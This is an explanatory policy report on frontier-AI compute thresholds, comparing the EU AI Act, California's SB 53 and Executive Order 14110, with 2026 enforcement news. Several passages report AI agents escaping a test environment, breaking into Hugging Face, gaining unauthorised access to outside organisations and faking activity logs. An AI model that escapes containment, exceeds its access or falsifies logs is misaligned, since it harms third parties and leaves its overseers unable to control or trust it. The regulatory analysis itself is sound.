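The chapter's Commitment 8 covers how companies organise their work on risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. They must describe this division in their frameworks, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report came out in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began, and offers a checklist for assigning the responsibilities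 because that measure needed the most clarification.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still meet the duties of Article 55, because they come from the Act itself, but it has to prove compliance in its own way. Its Llama 3.1 405B was on the market before 2 August 2025, and providers of such models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

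### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Providers had duties for the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents and information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market, and impose fines. The Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models.

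The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies, the limit is €15 million, which can be far more than 3% of their turnover. Refusing a request for information can by itself bring a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

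The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The threshold has therefore already affected how the AI Office treats companies, even though the office has not made public which models it places above 10^25 FLOP.

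Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with certain companies. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but that duty belongs to the lower tier, so the figure does not show how many companies have models above 10^25 FLOP.

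Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the safety questions urgent. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. However, Euractiv links to its own earlier story, which says OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post, or if the AI Office received it without telling Parliament.

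In October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) also quotes Virkkunen's view that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises the Euronews findings.

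Constantin reports that lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If that exclusion covers everything a company does before release, Article 55 does not apply to a model that breaks out of a laboratory test.

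The rest of the Act makes such a broad exclusion hard to accept. Article 55 mentions risks from the development of a model, and Article 52 can require a notice before training begins. Neither provision would make much sense if the duties started only at release. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that a company never intends to sell, since the notice and the duties apply to providers who place models on the market. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question because they do not bind courts. If the lawyers are right, a company could train a model well above 10^25 FLOP and use it internally without having to notify the Commission or meet the other duties.

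As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider under these rules, designated any model below the threshold or ruled on any rebuttal. Four months is a short time for such decisions. According to Euractiv, an unanswered request leads to a second request before any fine, so the lack of fines does not show that companies comply. The scientific panel, whose alerts can start a designation, held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

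Notifications are harder to trace, because companies send them to the AI Office in private. The extra questions on Article 55 suggest that the AI Office has a working list of providers with systemic-risk models, but it could have compiled it from notices, from the Code's signatories or from its own estimates. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, so outsiders have to rely on their own compute estimates to judge which models the EU threshold covers.

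## What does California's SB 53 require above 10^26 operations?

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models and report dangerous incidents. Those with high revenue must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and send California summaries of the risks from their own use of their models. The law does not require any company to disclose that a training run is under way or how much compute a model took. By contrast, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs to the Commerce Department, and the EU AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission.

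### Whom the law covers, and from when

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power to train it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

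A company comes under the law when it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, even before the training passes that threshold. Suppose a company starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier. The run takes about 87 days and passes 10^26 on the 29th, but the company is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that has only planned such a run is not yet a frontier developer. By contrast, the EU's two-week deadline can start when a company plans a run, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered runs planned for the next six months.

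Whether a half-trained model counts as a frontier model is less clear. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, the same wording that caused trouble in Executive Order 14110. On a strict reading, an accident on the tenth day of the run would not involve a frontier model, so the company would not have to report it. But the statute also refers to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes little sense unless the term includes models still in training, so the broader reading fits the statute better.

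The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal did not settle whether such a developer would be covered. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use.

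Unlike the executive order, SB 53 sets no thresholds for computing clusters or biological models. A cloud provider that never trains a large model has no duties under it. Neither does a laboratory that trains a model only on genetic sequences, whatever the compute, because the law covers only models trained on a broad data set.

The revenue test does not count money raised from investors, so a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and few customers stays in the lower tier, even if its model is larger than any competitor's. A small laboratory controlled by a large corporation is in the upper tier, because the corporation's revenue counts too. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 moves up in January 2027.

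### What each tier must do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it at least once a year |
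| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No further duty |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the Office summaries of any assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
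| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers would tell their customers most of this anyway. They can put the information in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

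A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the use of outside assessors. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. However, the company must then comply with its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

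SB 53 follows only part of Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. Under the law, the company itself examines its models more closely, chooses the capability thresholds and selects the safeguards. The state can hold the company to these choices but can't replace them with stricter ones.

The duty to report on internal use covers models that the public may never see. It applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that this kind of drafting rewards companies for assessing less, or less rigorously. A large developer could still assess these risks superficially, but it could not easily skip the work, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

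Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Summaries of the law often omit serious injuries. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

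The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

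Frontier developers do not have to report every catastrophic risk they find. The 15-day duty applies to a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
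- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the first three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53. In Europe, a company that follows the Code of Practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

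An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the statute requires disclosure within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the incident, which might be the police. The National Law Review instead describes this rule as a shorter deadline for notifying the Office of Emergency Services.

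### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. These rules refer to foundation models in general, so the danger may come from one of the developer's smaller models. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

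Many people at an AI company, such as an engineer who maintains the training cluster, could learn of a danger without being responsible for managing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed the group of protected employees. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations of the law. An employee outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no law has the least protection.

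Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. The maximum for a large developer is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU AI Act allows a fine of up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover.

### The frameworks companies have published

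Most of the best-known developers already had safety policies when the law took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not show which companies are large frontier developers under SB 53, because companies had been publishing such policies voluntarily since 2023 and can do so without ever having trained a model near 10^26 operations. The law created no register of covered companies, so it is hard to tell whether a company without a framework is breaking the law or is below the threshold.

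Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, presents a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. The company keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and kept its older Preparedness Framework. The new framework's contents list includes harmful manipulation, which the European Code covers and SB 53 does not.

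SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so the Attorney General may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments as competition grows. That is true of commitments in the framework, though a company may still abandon one if it publishes the change and its reasons.

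Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but described them as having "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A framework can have all these faults and still satisfy SB 53, because the law only requires the company to describe how it approaches each subject.

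### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model with that rating. According to the Midas Project, the rating meant that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI released it without them.

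OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model had both high cyber risk and the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only indirect tests for such autonomy, none of them definitive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

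The case shows a difficulty in enforcing rules that the regulated company writes. The Attorney General can enforce a precise commitment more easily than a vague one, because a company accused of breaking a vague commitment can argue that it complied. A cautious legal department will therefore prefer vague wording, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard to prevent it.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), but the investigation in that story concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot. Bonta later announced an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*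 (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, mentions security commitments OpenAI made during its corporate restructuring and general state laws, such as those on consumer protection and data security. The investigation is therefore weak evidence that California is enforcing SB 53.

### What the state has received

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened an online portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The number of submissions is not public. SB 53 exempts the submissions from California's public records law, and the Office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The official listing for that summary, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*,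 shows no filing yet.

The public will learn little about individual companies, because the summary of incidents must be anonymised and aggregated. The Attorney General will publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports, but the law doesn't require one for internal-use risks. The Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor, though CalMatters (2025) noted that trade secrets may be removed first.

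At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

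The official's conclusion is open to argument. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could apply. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the case in July, they did not know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, and Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to establish. But the attack must also have shown a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the most difficult condition to satisfy. A company must judge this itself before it reports, often with less information than a proper investigation would produce.

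### Trust and verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Researchers associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published this long guide to implementing the law in November 2026. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what the companies say. The report calls the law a critical first step but finds that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It treats some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Of its thirteen authors, one has since joined the Office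 of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the group knows the subject well but is not fully independent.

Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected before the law took effect that it provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports this objection, since it requires no audit and does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a model or demand a company's test results. The first year went largely as the group predicted. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a watchdog comparing public documents, and the state's reporting system did not reveal the Hugging Face attack.

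On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and authority to order an emergency shutdown. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that two recently signed laws set up systems for approving and registering AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so compulsory testing enacted in 2027 would normally begin in January 2028.

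## Which models and companies does each rule catch?

Whether a model passes a compute threshold depends on which operations its developer has to count. The European Commission has published several pages of instructions for counting them, while California's SB 53 has one sentence on it. Executive Order 14110 defined an operation but did not explain which operations counted as training. The rules also differ in how they treat small companies and companies that build on someone else's model.

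### What goes into the EU total

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which a recital describes as the computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. The Commission set this general rule rather than listing every such activity because methods change quickly.

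Pre-training and fine-tuning clearly count. Reinforcement learning also counts because it updates the model's parameters, although the guidelines do not name it. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The general rule should also cover the computation used to generate the attempts, since the model learns from them.

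Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is data generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. If the data is not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges several models, or starts from existing weights, must add the compute used to produce those weights.

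The Commission lets providers leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- evaluations and red-team tests, which examine the model without improving it;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments or trials that lead to a more efficient method;
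- training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the model in question, a technique called distillation;
- training helper models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations during training in order to save memory.

The exclusion for parent models could matter most. Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a parent model that took 8 × 10^25. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate any private training data but not the compute used to train the parent, so it may well stay below 10^25. The Commission might treat the small model as a later stage of the parent if the same company made both, because it regards everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as one model. That reasoning doesn't apply if another company made the parent. A model can also gain capability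 from other work that the totals leave out, including computation it uses while answering a question.

Providers can choose how to estimate their compute, for example with either of the two formulas described earlier, but they must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, does not lower the total.

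The 30% margin of error makes the threshold slightly imprecise. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might actually use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Its estimate would not require it to notify the Commission, but it would have to do so once it learned from its records that the total had passed 10^25.

For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters. A company therefore excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data when it checks whether its model is general-purpose, but includes it when it checks for systemic risk.

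### The American wording

SB 53 has one sentence on how to count compute. It adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to that of the original training run, so it is clearer than the European guidelines about how to treat reinforcement learning. The law does not address synthetic data, merged models or reward models, and it gives no method for estimating compute and no margin of error.

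In a close case, synthetic data could decide whether California's law covers a company. A company might spend 9 × 10^25 operations on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating private training text. By the European method, its total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the company could argue that generating the text was not part of any training run, which would keep it below the threshold. The state could reply that the law lists what the total must include without ruling out other work.

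Executive Order 14110 applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Taken literally, this definition counts storing a number as an operation, although the usual formula for training compute counts only multiplications and additions.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have brought the compute count closer to industry practice. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. The compute used to generate synthetic data would probably not have counted, because generating data is not itself learning.

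### The EU's one-third rule for modified models

Thousands of developers fine-tune models that other companies have released, and the Commission did not want to regulate all of them. In its view, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission compares two amounts of compute:

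compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original

The test is relative because the same extra training takes more compute on a bigger model. By a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison. The modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, that compute would cost about $9 million. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

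Often the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took to train and cannot estimate it. The Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower limit. If Meta had not published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a company could have used only about a quarter as much compute to modify it before becoming a provider.

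A company that retrains a model with systemic risk and passes the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and meet all the duties of the top tier. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such extensive retraining would change the risks. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company need only document its changes and the data it used for them.

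The test leaves a gap just above 10^25. Suppose a company takes another firm's model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.4 × 10^24. The new version totals 1.04 × 10^25, but the modification is only 30% of the original compute, so the company is not a provider on the indicative test. The original model is still below the threshold. Nobody would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the company a provider. If the company had added 4 × 10^24 instead, it would have become the provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25.

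A company can become a provider without training a model. If a foreign developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### Does SB 53 cover a company that builds on another's model?

California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and two definitions in SB 53 seem to conflict on whether a developer who modifies someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model by its total compute, including modifications a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough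 computing power to pass the threshold, which suggests that only the compute that person uses counts.

Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. If the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total, the second company is a frontier developer. If only its own compute counts, neither company is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report on the model.

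Some legal advice leans towards caution. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, told companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. Such advice is weak evidence of what the law means, because lawyers prepare clients for the less favourable reading.

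The narrower reading, under which a company counts only its own compute, fits the law better. California's legislature had already written an explicit rule for modified models in SB 1047. According to *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, it covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. SB 53, from the same sponsor, contains no such clause.

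The wider reading would also have odd results. A student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have all of that compute counted as their own, and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the new version. The word "material" might exclude so small a change, but SB 53 does not define it. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the narrower reading allows a frontier model to have no frontier developer, and the Legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, since it wanted to track the most advanced models. A court could reasonably adopt either reading for a company that had heavily retrained someone else's model.

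### Company size and location

SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers already above the compute threshold, so a corporation with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both thresholds.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The increase moved developers with revenue between those figures into the lighter tier.

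Revenue indicates fairly well which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A model stolen from a start-up is as capable as an identical one stolen from a large company. Small firms also need the revenue test's protection less than it seems, because the computing for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A company that can raise that much can probably afford to write a safety framework. The Legislature accepted part of this objection in its findings, which say that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

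Neither the executive order's reporting duty nor the EU's top tier depends on revenue. The Commerce Department expected the cost of computing alone to exclude small businesses from the reporting duty.

The rules also differ in how they treat a developer's location. Under Commerce's proposal, the foreign branch of an American company would have had to report a large training run in China, but a Chinese company there would not. The EU rules cover either company if it supplies its model in the EU. They can also cover a model used only internally if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. SB 53's definitions do not mention where a developer is based.

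### Four models under the three rules

The cases below show how these differences combine. Each developer is an American firm that offers a broadly capable language model in Europe and California. A rich firm is one with revenue above $500 million. The executive order column shows the position before the order was revoked.

| Case | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A rich firm's model at 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
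| (b) A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered, lighter duties only |
| (c) A rich firm's base model at 8 × 10^25, with 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning added | Probably covered; unclear under the 2024 proposal | Covered from the base model onwards | Covered, heavier duties |
| (d) A firm that spends 2 × 10^25 modifying another firm's open model of 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered; the firm becomes a provider | Not covered |

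The EU rules cover all four models. The model in case (a) was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so it passes only the European threshold. California's law doesn't cover it, however wealthy the firm is. The US executive order might still have required the firm to report its computing cluster.

The start-up in case (b) has the largest model of the four. In Europe it has the same duties as the richest companies, but in California it has fewer duties than the firm in case (c), whose model took just over half as much compute.

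Case (c) depends on adding the two stages, which gives 1.1 × 10^26. The EU and California both require developers to do this for their own models. The executive order referred to the computing power used for a "model", which also suggests a single total, but Commerce's proposal left open how to treat separate runs.

The firm in case (c) is only 10% above the American threshold, so its method of estimation matters. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^25 would be within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows. This error would make no difference under the EU rules, since both figures are far above 10^25, but a firm that relied on the lower figure would conclude that SB 53 did not apply to it. The firm could also fall below the American threshold by undercounting reinforcement learning. If two-thirds of its reinforcement learning compute went into generating attempts and it counted only the parameter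 updates, its total would be 9 × 10^25. That would be hard to defend under SB 53, which refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning and not just to the updates.

In case (d), the modification used 40% as much compute as the original model, which exceeds the one-third threshold. The original was above 10^25, so the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the firm must notify the Commission. In California, the firm is below the threshold even if the original developer's compute is counted, because the total is 7 × 10^25.

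If the firm had used the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a larger model, one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have been only 22% of the original model's compute, and the firm would not have become a provider in Europe. Yet the resulting model would have taken over 50% more total compute than the one built from the smaller original.

### Who can check the figures?

None of the three rules gave regulators an independent technical means of measuring a developer's training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures from the developers themselves. None had the technical means to confirm a reported total, establish that a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs, or rule out that it had split its training to avoid a threshold. Ansari does not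 discuss California, which has even less information because SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute at all.

The EU's AI Office can demand the documents behind a provider's estimate. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis of the US reporting duty, lets the government inspect a company's books, records and premises and take sworn testimony. Under the proposed federal rule, a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year in prison for those responsible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a large training run, but a prison term is a serious penalty. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power of inspection.

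Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial check, which Ansari rates as ready to use now. However, each cloud company sees only its own customers' usage, so a developer could split its work among several companies, and a developer that uses its own data centres does not appear in these records. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

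Counting operations on the chips themselves would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track them, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, not to stop a developer from falsifying the total. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which puts it in the 2030s. Even a tamper-proof meter would count evaluations, failed experiments and repeated calculations along with everything else, so someone would still have to decide which work belongs in the European total.

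When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The present compute threshold is hard to verify, since an outsider usually cannot tell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. The revenue threshold is easier to verify, at least for listed companies, which publish audited accounts.

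## Why was the federal reporting duty dropped?

President Trump ended the federal reporting duty by revoking Executive Order 14110 as a whole. The official repeal documents contain no criticism of the 10^26 threshold. Republicans in Congress had attacked the law that Biden relied on, and trade associations had complained about paperwork and leaks. But Trump had promised to repeal the order, and would probably have done so whatever measure it used.

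### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 executive actions of the Biden administration. The reasons given in its introduction concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy. AI appears only in the title of Executive Order 14110, which is listed among the revoked actions.

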